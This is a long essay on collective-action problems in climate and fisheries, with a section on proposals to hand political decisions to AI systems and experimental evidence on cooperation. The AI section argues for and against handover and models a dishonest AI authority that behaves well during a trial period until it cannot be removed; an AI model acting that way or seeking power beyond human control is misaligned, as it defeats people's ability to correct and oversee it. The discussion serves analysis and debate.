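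According to the Prindle Institute, the philosopher Martino Traxler would avoid overburdening rich countries because so much depends on keeping them in the agreement. This may well be practical, but it gives extra weight to whoever can do the most harm by leaving, so the division of the burden that everyone will accept may not be impartial.

Payments between governments also don't reach the miners of Bełchatów unless their own government passes them on. Colgan and colleagues think researchers have neglected compensation within countries, and they compare climate policy with the abolition of slavery. The British Parliament compensated slave owners for the people it freed, which helped get the law passed, though many people today find it appalling that the money went to the owners. In the United States, bargaining broke down and the country fought a civil war.

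## The view that an impartial AI could be the outside authority

Whoever divides a burden among countries should have no stake in the result, but such people are hard to find. Diplomats represent their own governments, ministers answer to voters, and a warden paid by a rich herder will want to please that herder. An AI system has no cattle, home country or voters of its own, so some people have proposed giving one the role that Hobbes gave to a sovereign.

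### Where a machine might beat a human warden

Human authorities often know too little, cost too much, plan only a few years ahead or use their power for their own gain. The examples of the herders and the fishery give a rough idea of how much an AI system might improve on human authorities.

Ostrom's warden was right 70 per cent of the time, and his fines of 2 left both herders worse off than they would have been with no warden. Suppose an AI system that reads satellite pictures is right 95 per cent of the time and the fine is still 2. If the neighbour holds back, a herder gets an average of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 for holding back too and 11 − 1.9 = 9.1 for overgrazing. Both hold back, and mistaken fines cost each herder an average of only 0.1 a year.

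A cheap warden also eases the second-order problem. A hundred herders who would each gain 10 from a warden won't hire one for 200, because each hopes the others will pay. If software did the job for 8, any one of them could pay for it alone and come out 2 ahead. *AI and Leviathan Part III*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues more generally that the costs of bargaining, monitoring and enforcement shape institutions, and that AI will probably change those costs dramatically.

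An AI system could also keep the same discount rate through every election. A ministry that discounted the future at 20 per cent would keep 36,800 tonnes of fish in the costly fishery, while a system that used 5 per cent would keep 50,000. And a machine that wanted nothing for itself would not take 18 of the herders' 20 units, as the warden did.

Somebody still has to choose the discount rate, though, and the herder who buys the software may also get to adjust it.

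### The Green Leviathan

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, asks whether AI can save the planet, and whether people would have to give up their political freedom in return. His later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), describes a scenario in which people cannot cope with their freedom, so they let an AI system govern the earth for their own good. He compares this ruler to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it.

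Coeckelbergh uses the scenario, which he calls science fiction, to present a dilemma. If people do as they like, climate change gets worse. A ruler who forces them to change takes away their negative freedom, the absence of interference. A gentler ruler could nudge them by making the greener choice easier, much as online shops use AI to recommend products. Nudging forbids nothing, but it bypasses people's reasoning and so takes away their positive freedom, or self-mastery.

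His solution is to think about freedom differently. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum hold that people are free if they can actually do things such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. An islander whose home is flooding is losing freedom in this sense, so a limit on other people's emissions may protect more freedom than it removes. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every climate law as a loss of liberty, but it doesn't settle who should enforce the law. An AI ruler would still take away people's part in politics, even if it protected their other freedoms.

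Coeckelbergh also doubts that AI stands outside the problem. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and companies sell AI to the oil and gas industry to help it extract more fuel. His most persuasive argument is that people have to negotiate in public who should change their way of life to save whom, because scientific and technical expertise alone is not enough to decide this.

### The handover debate of 2026

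The idea later spread among people who build AI. Handover is the proposal that people should let AI systems make the most important collective decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes this definition from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and defended handover that October in "Against Against Handover". Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue the goals people intend, may serve those interests best by being in control.

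Alexander compares the state to a service provider. If the comparison is right, people should care mainly about how well they are governed, just as they care more about whether the lights stay on than about who runs the power station. His five proposals, from weakest to strongest, are Kemalist AI, President Claude (named after Anthropic's AI system), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people would build a godlike AI, become convinced it was fully aligned, and let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying he would prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

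As Parekh and Teslo present it, this case rests on how well an aligned AI would look after people, so it would apply just as well to a society with no collective-action problems.

Teslo, a scientist and writer, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of this view. This is a rough impression, since Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it.

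### Virtue, competence and speed

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a longer argument for handover. A pseudonymous utilitarian blogger wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The blogger argues that designers can aim for virtue when they build an AI system, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. The blogger also argues that AI systems will become much more intelligent than people and will decide faster, which matters if technology starts to change very quickly.

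Bentham's Bulldog briefly raises a collective action problem, worrying that future powers will squander the "cosmic commons", the resources of space, by spending them on competition with one another. This is the tragedy of the fishery on an enormous scale, but the essay mentions it as one of several hard problems and depends little on it.

Their remarks on motivation come closer to the common explanation of collective failure. People who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change what they do. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that AI advice would not be enough, because people would hear it and carry on as before. The evidence is everyday observation, and the examples differ from the herders' problem. Each herder would gain from a limit on both herds and would vote for one, so an authority that enforced it would be giving the herders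 what they want. An authority that enforced charity would be overruling people who don't want to give their money away, since they wouldn't vote to make themselves do it.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand power to today's AI systems. They first want strong evidence that an AI isn't hiding other motives, and stable preferences that still change in response to good arguments. They also want proven skill at moral philosophy and a record of sound low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. The handover could then be gradual. If governments gave AI systems political rights, the systems might eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Humans could keep the solar system and leave the rest of space to the machines.

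Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that humans would lose their say by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that few people object to denying children the vote. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that taking part in politics is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. If so, a human veto leads to worse decisions once the AI has better judgment, just as letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would make his play worse.

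The chess comparison fits only some decisions. Everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, so anyone can check that Carlsen is better. A fish quota is a little like that, because a later survey can show whether the stock grew. But the three countries that must cut 20 units of emissions have three fair ways to divide the cuts, and no later result would show which was right.

### Helping people decide

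A milder proposal is for AI to help people negotiate, forecast and verify while people still make the decisions. Such a system would be an adviser, not an outside authority. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes a race in which some people build AI that empowers humans and technology that helps them coordinate, while others build technology that disempowers them. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, takes a similar view. It predicts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that we must therefore accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise".

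Verification alone could do a lot. When the two herders met every year and could see each other's herds, holding back paid at discount rates of up to 1,000 per cent. Suppose instead that a herder can hide overgrazing for *n* years. The cheat gets 11 a year until the neighbour finds out and stops holding back, and nothing after that. With δ again as the discount factor, holding back is at least as good if

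δⁿ ≥ 1/11

| Cheating stays hidden for | Highest discount rate at which holding back pays |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000% |
| 5 years | 62% |
| 20 years | 13% |
| 30 years | 8% |

If AI cut the time it takes to discover cheating from thirty years to one, even very impatient neighbours could keep their own agreement without anyone ruling them. In a group of a hundred, it could also identify the cheater, so the others wouldn't have to punish everybody.

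But good information only helps if the users can respond to it. Two trawler crews that will never meet again can ignore a perfect report of each other's catch. A country that responds to another's broken climate promise by burning more coal also harms itself and everyone else.

AI advice can also turn into power. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes an AI model that the French government produced to help Parliament consider amendments. In the United States, 20 per cent of staff in state legislatures reported using AI and another 40 per cent were considering it. If legislators use it mainly to write down what party leaders or powerful interest groups want, they will give away their own power, even if nobody passes a law to transfer it.

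### The case against handover

Teslo opens with a remark by somebody who builds AI at one of the big companies. He didn't want an AI to rule humanity permanently, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, though he thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo finds even the happy version of this future closer to a dystopia. She can't see what democracy would mean in it, or when most of humanity would get the chance to consent. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and asks how people would remain useful to one another.

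Her point about consent would hold even if the AI were excellent and fish stocks recovered under it. Herders who vote for a fine have agreed to be coerced, but people placed under a godlike AI because a few engineers were satisfied with it have not.

*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) starts from a feeling that Zhou had after several recent experiences. A speaker Zhou had wanted to hear showed slides full of words that Claude had obviously written, and a friend used Claude to break a speed record in a video game the friend had never speedrun. Zhou felt the same way on reading Alexander's prompt. The slides and the game record are small cases in which a machine did something for a person and did not fail, so people could object to a perfect AI government for a similar reason. Alanya's fishers got more from their rotation than a fair share of the fish, because they had also worked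 it out among themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is unwanted, but thinks that every known alternative except not building superintelligent AI is worse or would soon break down. He says most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have nothing better to offer. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom Mowshowitz discusses, wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak accepts that this will fail at the present pace of progress. His plan would require a cap on that pace, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

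Adopting a cap of this kind is itself a collective-action problem, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, just as a herder who holds back alone ends up with −1. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says that some people who build AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Without such a force, people might end up under AI rule because they failed to solve a collective-action problem, without ever having chosen AI rule as a remedy for one.

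### The company leaders' quarrel

The argument became front-page business news on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that top executives were increasingly resisting the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

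Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Mittiga takes nearly the opposite view, that safety comes before democratic rights in an emergency.

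Amodei also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

Some observers didn't accept the denial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample was a 2023 Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by God in a box", and Mowshowitz doubts the company had fully approved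 it.

These companies are competitors, so each has a reason to make the others look dangerous. Their leaders' private beliefs are also poor evidence of whether AI rule would work. The quarrel does show that Amodei, Altman, Wang and Suleyman all thought it wise to be seen supporting human control.

Amodei's distinction between AI that governs people and AI that does tasks for them is close to the one between an authority and an adviser. But an adviser can become an authority in practice. If a fisheries minister routinely signs whatever catch limits an AI system proposes because nobody in the ministry can check them, the system is effectively setting the limits, even though the minister holds the legal power.

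### Who would set the goal?

An AI system that manages a fishery has to use some discount rate, which sets how much future profits count relative to present ones. It could calculate the most profitable stock for every rate, but those calculations would not determine which rate to use. The choice affects fishers with loans to repay this year differently from children who will want fish in 2080, so even an AI with no interests of its own would have to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

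Bentham's Bulldog argues that a sufficiently wise AI should find and follow objective moral truths if they exist, and that otherwise it should decide as a parliament of moral theories would. Each theory would hold seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection, so three theories might hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the seats.

The three countries show how much depends on the seats. Suppose the parliament simply averages the three fair rules by their share of seats. The countries would then have to make these cuts:

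| Seats for equal percentages, past emissions and income | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 20, 30 and 50 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Country C would much prefer the top row and Country B the bottom one. The countries would have to trust the machine's estimate of what people would believe if they had reflected perfectly, because nobody can count those beliefs the way a real parliament counts votes.

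If an AI were told to arrange the world as it saw fit, the people who trained it would still have shaped its goal, perhaps without meaning to, because its answer would come from its training.

### Can anyone check that it is disinterested?

An AI with no stake in a shared resource could still be partial. It might favour the company that trained it or the government that pays for it, or pursue an aim nobody intended. Bentham's Bulldog takes this risk seriously and suggests that several countries could build the AI together. Governments could also require the leading systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before anyone carries it out.

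The value of that agreement depends on why the systems agree. Suppose each of the three has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden bias towards the herder with twelve cows. If the biases arise independently, the chance that all three have it is one in a thousand. If half of the risk comes from something they share, such as similar training texts, the chance is at least one in twenty, however many systems are added.

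Bentham's Bulldog also wants a trial period with low stakes. A trial is a good way to catch an incompetent system, but a dishonest one might behave well because it was on trial. The long horizon that makes an AI authority attractive would also help a dishonest one to pass. Suppose a dishonest warden can either take 18 from the herders now and lose the job, or behave for ten years, until nobody can dismiss him, and then take 18 every year for ever. At a discount rate of 40 per cent, the later takings are worth only about 2 today, so he steals at once and the herders find him out. At 5 per cent they are worth more than 200, so he waits.

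People would therefore need some evidence besides good behaviour. Researchers could try to read an AI's motives from its internal workings. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as another kind of proof and expects the methods to be good enough eventually, but gives no date.

### Can people take the power back?

Voters who dislike a parliament can elect a different one, and customers who dislike a service provider can sometimes switch. Both depend on people being able to tell whether they are being served well. Theories of government generally assume that rulers and ruled understand the world about equally well, so citizens, courts and newspapers can judge what a ruler has done. If an AI system understood far more than its subjects, they might not be able to tell a painful but wise decision from a bad one, which would make the comparison with elected representatives much weaker.

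Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover of power to AI to be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. They also point out that human rule has its own dangers, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. But the two risks differ, because people who keep power can still hand it over later, while people who have handed it over can get it back only if the AI complies or they have kept enough force to compel it. Hobbes would have said that an AI that people could compel in this way was not sovereign.

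A right of withdrawal also lets impatient voters remove a good authority. The British Climate Change Act has this weakness, because any later Parliament can repeal it. A delay before withdrawal takes effect might help. The herder with present bias never wants to rest the field today but gladly agrees to rest it next year. This herder would end the grazing limit if withdrawal took effect at once, but would keep it if withdrawal took a year, because the choice would then be about next year.

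The same delay would give a dishonest AI a year's warning that people meant to remove it. The delay would also do nothing about voters who have consistently decided that they don't want to pay. Making an AI authority harder for its subjects to remove would also make it harder to correct.

### Would rival states install the same AI?

An authority over the climate or the high seas would have to govern states that distrust one another. China and the United States would each have good reason to doubt that a system built by the other was neutral. The international project that Bentham's Bulldog suggests might help, but its members would have to agree on who builds the system, what it values, who guards the computers and who may inspect them. Creating the project is a second-order collective problem, because a state that stayed outside could still enjoy the stable climate that the others paid for.

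Neutrality wouldn't remove a country's reasons to refuse, either. If the full cut is worth only 8 to each of the three countries, an AI that picked one of the fair rules would be choosing which country loses. It could be more useful if it found the payments that leave all three better off, but a mediator could do that without any authority over the countries. To impose a loss on one of them, the AI would need its own army or the use of someone else's.

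If each state relies on its own AI instead, the AIs will face the same dilemma as the herders. An AI that serves one herder will recommend overgrazing, because that herder gains more by overgrazing whatever the neighbour does. Parekh would like to see billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two running everything. That arrangement avoids a dictator, and the AIs might quickly find bargains that people miss, but every free rider would also have a very capable AI helping them.

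Rival states might agree more easily to a shared AI system that only monitors, for example by estimating each country's emissions or counting the boats on a fishing ground. Each government could check the figures against its own satellite data and leave the arrangement without having to defeat anyone.

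## Are people unwilling to act, or unwilling to act alone?

A herder who overgrazes may be unwilling to give up anything for the sake of the field, or may only be unwilling to hold back alone while the neighbour's cattle eat whatever grass is saved. The common explanation assumes that herders are unwilling to give up anything, so an outside authority would have to overrule them. If they are only unwilling to act alone, it might be enough to convince each of them that the others will act too.

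The outcome looks the same whether people are unwilling to act or only unwilling to act alone. Experimenters can tell the difference by changing what people expect others to do and seeing whether they behave differently. Economists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who contribute as long as they think others will.

### Saving together or losing the rest

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that many researchers have since used as a model of dangerous climate change. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the game and its later versions. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account without talking to the others, then sees what everyone paid. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left.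 If it falls short, each player has a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the group.

| Risk of losing the rest | Each keeps, if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the players were better off keeping their money. The failures at 90 per cent are harder to explain, because each player would have ended up with at least €16 more on average if the group had split the cost equally. Most of these groups fell just short of the target, which was the worst outcome because they had paid nearly the full amount and then probably lost the rest of their money as well.

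Impatience can't explain this, because the whole game takes one session. Each player should pay if the others will, and keep the money if they won't. If the other five players have paid €100 between them, the sixth does better by adding the last €20 and keeping the other €20 for certain. If the others pay nothing, the sixth can't reach the target even by giving up all €40. In the herders' dilemma, by contrast, overgrazing is the better choice whatever the neighbour does.

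If mistrust is the problem, talking should help, even if nobody can enforce what is said. Hurlstone and colleagues describe Tavoni and colleagues' version of the game, which had a 50 per cent risk. In some groups, the computer made half the players pay €4 a round for the first three rounds and let the others pay nothing, which left the players with unequal amounts of money. Only 20 per cent of these groups reached the target, compared with 50 per cent of groups that started out equal. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the figures rose to 60 per cent for unequal groups and 70 per cent for equal ones, even though the pledges were not binding and Hobbes would have called them mere words.

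*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that, in a similar game, communication helped well-meaning players keep contributing when their group fell behind, but had no effect on the real free riders.

The game also makes cooperation easier than in real life, because the players know exactly how much is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied this in a version in which ten players bought tokens to avoid losing €15 each. When the players knew they needed exactly 150 tokens, 80 per cent of groups succeeded. When the number could be anything from 100 to 200, only 10 per cent did. In a later experiment, a range as narrow as 145 to 155 halved the success rate to 40 per cent, and no group succeeded with a wider one.

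Uncertainty about the target brings back the herders' dilemma. After the first few cheap tokens, each token a player contributed cost €1. With a known target of 150, a player in a group that is just on target saves €1 by withholding a token and loses €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding a token raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. On average, that costs the player 15 cents, less than the €1 saved, so each player has a reason to withhold it even though it costs the whole group €1.50. Goodwill achieves much more when everybody knows where the danger begins, and climate scientists can't say exactly where that is.

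### When the reward comes late

Jacquet and colleagues delayed the reward in a 2013 version of Milinski's game. Each player again had €40 to contribute towards a group target of €120, but now there was also a reward of €45 per player. If the group fell short, it had a 90 per cent chance of losing this reward.

Hurlstone and colleagues report in their review that 70 per cent of groups succeeded when the reward came the next day, 36 per cent when it came after seven weeks, and none when it went into planting oak trees. The result for trees seems to strongly support the common explanation.

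The result for seven weeks is less clear. A player whose group succeeds gives up €20 now and gains €40.50 later on average, since groups that fail still have a 10 per cent chance of the €45. To prefer failure, a player would have to value money in seven weeks at less than half as much as money today. Even the herder with present bias, who valued everything in the future 30 per cent less, would choose to pay. The delay may have lowered the success rate more by making players doubt that the others would still think the reward worth paying for than by making it unattractive to them. But there were only about ten groups for each delay, so the drop from 70 to 36 per cent came from about three groups.

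With the trees, a successful group gave up €120 and got nothing back, so a purely selfish player would have paid nothing. Yet many players paid at first, and one of the eleven groups reached €116, according to Jacquet's account in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. Jacquet found this promising because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another.

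Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), with 180 people at an Australian university and ten groups per condition. Nine of the ten groups reached the target when the reward came the next day, and two did when it went into planting trees. Even in the tree condition, players gave up an average of about $13 of their $40. Many began by paying their fair share and switched to paying nothing after the third round, by which time they had seen what the others were doing.

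Ten more groups played for trees, but read three short passages during the game, about death and what people leave behind, the helplessness of future generations, and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Seven of these groups reached the target. If players were simply unwilling to act, 750 words of text should not have changed their behavior so easily. But the passages made it fairly plain what the experimenters hoped players would do, and voters who hear such appeals for years may stop listening.

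### A vote that binds everyone

The game in *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) offers no reward at all for restraint. Five players share a pool of 100 units and can each take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow. Later groups can't thank or punish the players, who are in the same position as Gardiner's generations that never overlap.

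In the first version, each player decided alone how much to take. About 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, although they could have taken 20. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had been refilled, and none was left by the fourth group. In most groups, a minority of greedy players emptied the pool.

In the second version, each of the five players voted on how much everyone should take, and all of them received the median (middle) amount. All twenty pools survived to the end. Since a selfish player would vote for 20, voting could only preserve a pool if most players cared about the people who came after them.

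Voting worked for two reasons, and a rough calculation shows how much each contributed. Suppose 68 per cent of people are willing to take a fair share, and a group of five is chosen at random.

| | Chance that a group spares the pool | Chance that the pool survives five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone, so all five must hold back | 15% | Almost none |
| The median vote binds all, so three must hold back | 81% | 35% |
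| The same vote, if 88% are willing to hold back | 99% | 93% |

The vote stops one or two greedy players from ruining things for everyone, which accounts for the jump from 15 to 81 per cent. It also reassures people who would hold back if others did, because nobody can take more than anybody else. This reassurance matters a great deal over several generations. Hauser and colleagues found that 88 per cent of players voted for a fair share (bottom row).

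The rise from 68 to 88 per cent also roughly separates the players who were unwilling to act from those who were unwilling only to act alone. About a third refused to hold back when they decided individually, and about an eighth still refused when the rule covered everyone. By this measure, most of the refusers were unwilling only to act alone. This may overstate their willingness to act, because a vote for restraint costs the voter money only if it changes the median, while restraint itself always costs money.

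The vote failed when it didn't bind everyone. In another twenty pools, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two were free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate fifteen generations, and 84 per cent of pools lasted when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound three. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some countries.

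Full voting also worked under worse conditions. The pools did only slightly worse when another group was less likely to follow, and somewhat worse when players had to settle for 6 units each instead of 10. However, the players always knew exactly when the pool would collapse, and the computer enforced the result perfectly at no cost to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will accept a binding limit for the sake of strangers, but little evidence about whether they could set one up.

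Players who can't vote might still restrain one another. In Lohse and Waichman's *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (2020), players in a similar game could punish members of their own generation. This only partly sustained cooperation, perhaps because punishers spend their own money to benefit people they will never meet.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

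Ostrom's and Dal Bó's experiments showed that people obey a sanction more readily when they have chosen it. In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose one. Eighty-four people played in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each of thirty rounds, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without.

Everyone then got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, so with twelve members a player got back 0.13 tokens for each one contributed. Next, everyone got 20 more tokens. In the community with sanctions, players could spend a token to take three away from another member or to give another member one.

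| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing it in the first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average earnings in the first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Players choosing it in the last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution in the last round (out of 20) | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings in the last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, most players avoided the sanctions, and those who chose them did worse. By the end, nearly everyone had chosen them and was earning almost the maximum of 52 each, which was possible only if everyone contributed everything and nobody had to punish. About a fifth of the high contributors spent their own money punishing low contributors. That was enough to keep the system going, so in this game the second-order problem could be solved without everyone's help.

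Seven groups is a small sample, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries, using the original software and instructions. Five of the seven laboratories met the standard for success that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctions did not clearly raise earnings.

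The early aversion to sanctions was weaker than in 2006, and in all seven laboratories more than half of the players chose sanctions in the first round. But in every laboratory, players with sanctions earned less than the others in the first few rounds, and in Valencia they didn't pull clearly ahead until after round ten. If the players had held a single vote in round three, knowing only their own earnings, they might well have abolished the sanctions.

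### What people say they would pay

Laboratory players are mostly students, and they play for small sums. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk put four similar questions to nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, as part of a worldwide Gallup poll in 2021 and 2022. Asked whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69 per cent said yes, another 6 per cent would give less, and about a quarter would give nothing. A majority said yes in 114 countries. Overall, 89 per cent said their government should do more.

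They also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43, while the true figure was 69, and the average guess was too low in every country. People seem to think that the willing are a minority. Survey respondents often underestimate large shares, whatever the subject, because their guesses drift towards the middle, but that drift can't take a guess from 69 to below 50.

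The pattern is similar in the United States. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalysed an American survey by Sparkman and colleagues and found that every group underestimated how much support there was. The smallest gap was about 17 points, for Democrats estimating how many people worry about the climate. The largest was 42 points, for Fox News-watching Republicans estimating support for building renewable energy on public land, which 80 per cent of Americans in the survey supported.

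Low expectations of others could hold people back if they are conditional cooperators. Andre and his co-authors found that people who guessed one percentage point higher for the share of others willing to pay were 0.46 points more likely to say they would pay. If higher guesses made people more willing, correcting the whole 26-point gap between the guesses and the actual share would add about 12 points, raising the share from 69 to roughly 81 per cent. But the causation may run the other way, because people who are willing to pay tend to assume that others are too.

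More recent research suggests that telling people how many others care about climate change may not get them to act. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports that most earlier studies asked people what they would support. In 2024 and 2025, researchers ran five experiments with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States to see how people's beliefs about others relate to what they actually do, such as giving money or joining protests.

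This doesn't mean that people would refuse to act regardless of what others do. Hearing that 69 per cent of your compatriots *say* they would pay doesn't guarantee that they will. The players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment had a much stronger assurance, a rule that stopped any player from taking more than the others.

### Do they mean it?

People can say yes to a survey without paying anything, so Andre and his co-authors checked their question on about 2,000 Americans, who could give real money to a climate charity. Those who said they would pay the 1 per cent gave 43 per cent more than those who said they wouldn't. The answer is therefore some guide to what people will give, but people who said no also gave, so it doesn't cleanly separate those who will pay from those who won't. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues,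 2024), a companion study of Americans, found that beliefs about what others do and approve of predicted donations about as well as people's moral values did.

Votes are a harder test, and carbon prices have often failed it. About 59 per cent of voters in Washington State rejected one in 2016, and about 57 per cent rejected another in 2018. In France, the yellow vest protests made the government drop a planned rise in fuel tax. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer fuel charge to households, but the charge became so unpopular that Mark Carney's government ended it in April 2025.

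These defeats count against the idea that people only refuse to act alone, because a national tax applies to everyone in the country and voters need not fear that their neighbours will avoid paying. But some voters may have worried about free riders abroad, or distrusted the government with the money. The burden is also uneven, and a commuter with an old car and no bus service may pay far more than 1 per cent of their income.

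Swiss votes on climate policy show how much its form matters. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised the levy on heating fuel and taxed airline tickets. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and subsidised new heating systems. Taxpayers pay for subsidies too, but the cost doesn't appear on anyone's heating bill. These votes fit the common explanation better than any of the laboratory results do, since many of the people who wanted the goal had turned down a visible payment towards it.

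### Voting against a rule that would help

Voters may also reject a good rule because they misjudge how it will change other people's behavior. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, a 2018 paper by the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster, tested this idea in an experiment where people voted on whether to change the rules of a game like the herders'. The change lowered the payoff from each choice, but it also made cooperation the better choice, so everyone would end up better off. A majority voted against it.

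The herders' fine of 2 shows how this happens. It raises each herder's payoff from 0 to 10, because both start holding back. But a herder who assumes everyone will carry on as before expects the fine to lower their payoff from 0 to −2, so it is sensible for them to vote against it. They have failed to see that their neighbour will respond to the fine too, and are not being impatient or selfish.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster found that voters underestimated how much new rules would change other people's behavior, which made them more likely to reject rules that would have helped them. Voters also supported changes that offered an immediate benefit but gave everyone a reason to stop cooperating. A cut in fuel tax could appeal to voters for the same reason.

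If unwillingness to act alone is a large part of the problem, people should come to favour a rule more once they have lived under it and seen how others respond, as most of Gürerk's players did. Washington's legislature introduced a carbon market despite the two lost votes, and in 2024 about 62 per cent of voters opposed repealing it. That result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because by then the market was also funding projects that voters would have lost with its repeal.

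Stockholm is a cleaner example, though it concerns traffic rather than carbon. Most residents opposed a charge for driving into the centre, so in 2006 the city tried it for about seven months and then held a referendum. Drivers had seen the queues shrink, and a narrow majority voted to keep the charge.

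## What happened when governments took control of fisheries

A government has the kind of power over its fishing fleet that Hobbes wanted a sovereign to have over everybody. It can decide who may fish, cap the catch and prosecute cheats. If shared resources fail only because nobody makes people protect them, fish stocks in national waters should be healthy.

Government control has protected fish stocks in some countries. But Canada's northern cod, once among the richest fish stocks in the world, collapsed fifteen years after a single government took charge of it.

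### Northern cod under one government

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, fishers caught about 250,000 tonnes of them a year, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament. Then European factory trawlers arrived, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Between 1960 and 1975 the fleets took 8 million tonnes, as much as fishers had taken between 1500 and 1750, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Northern Cod* (2005).

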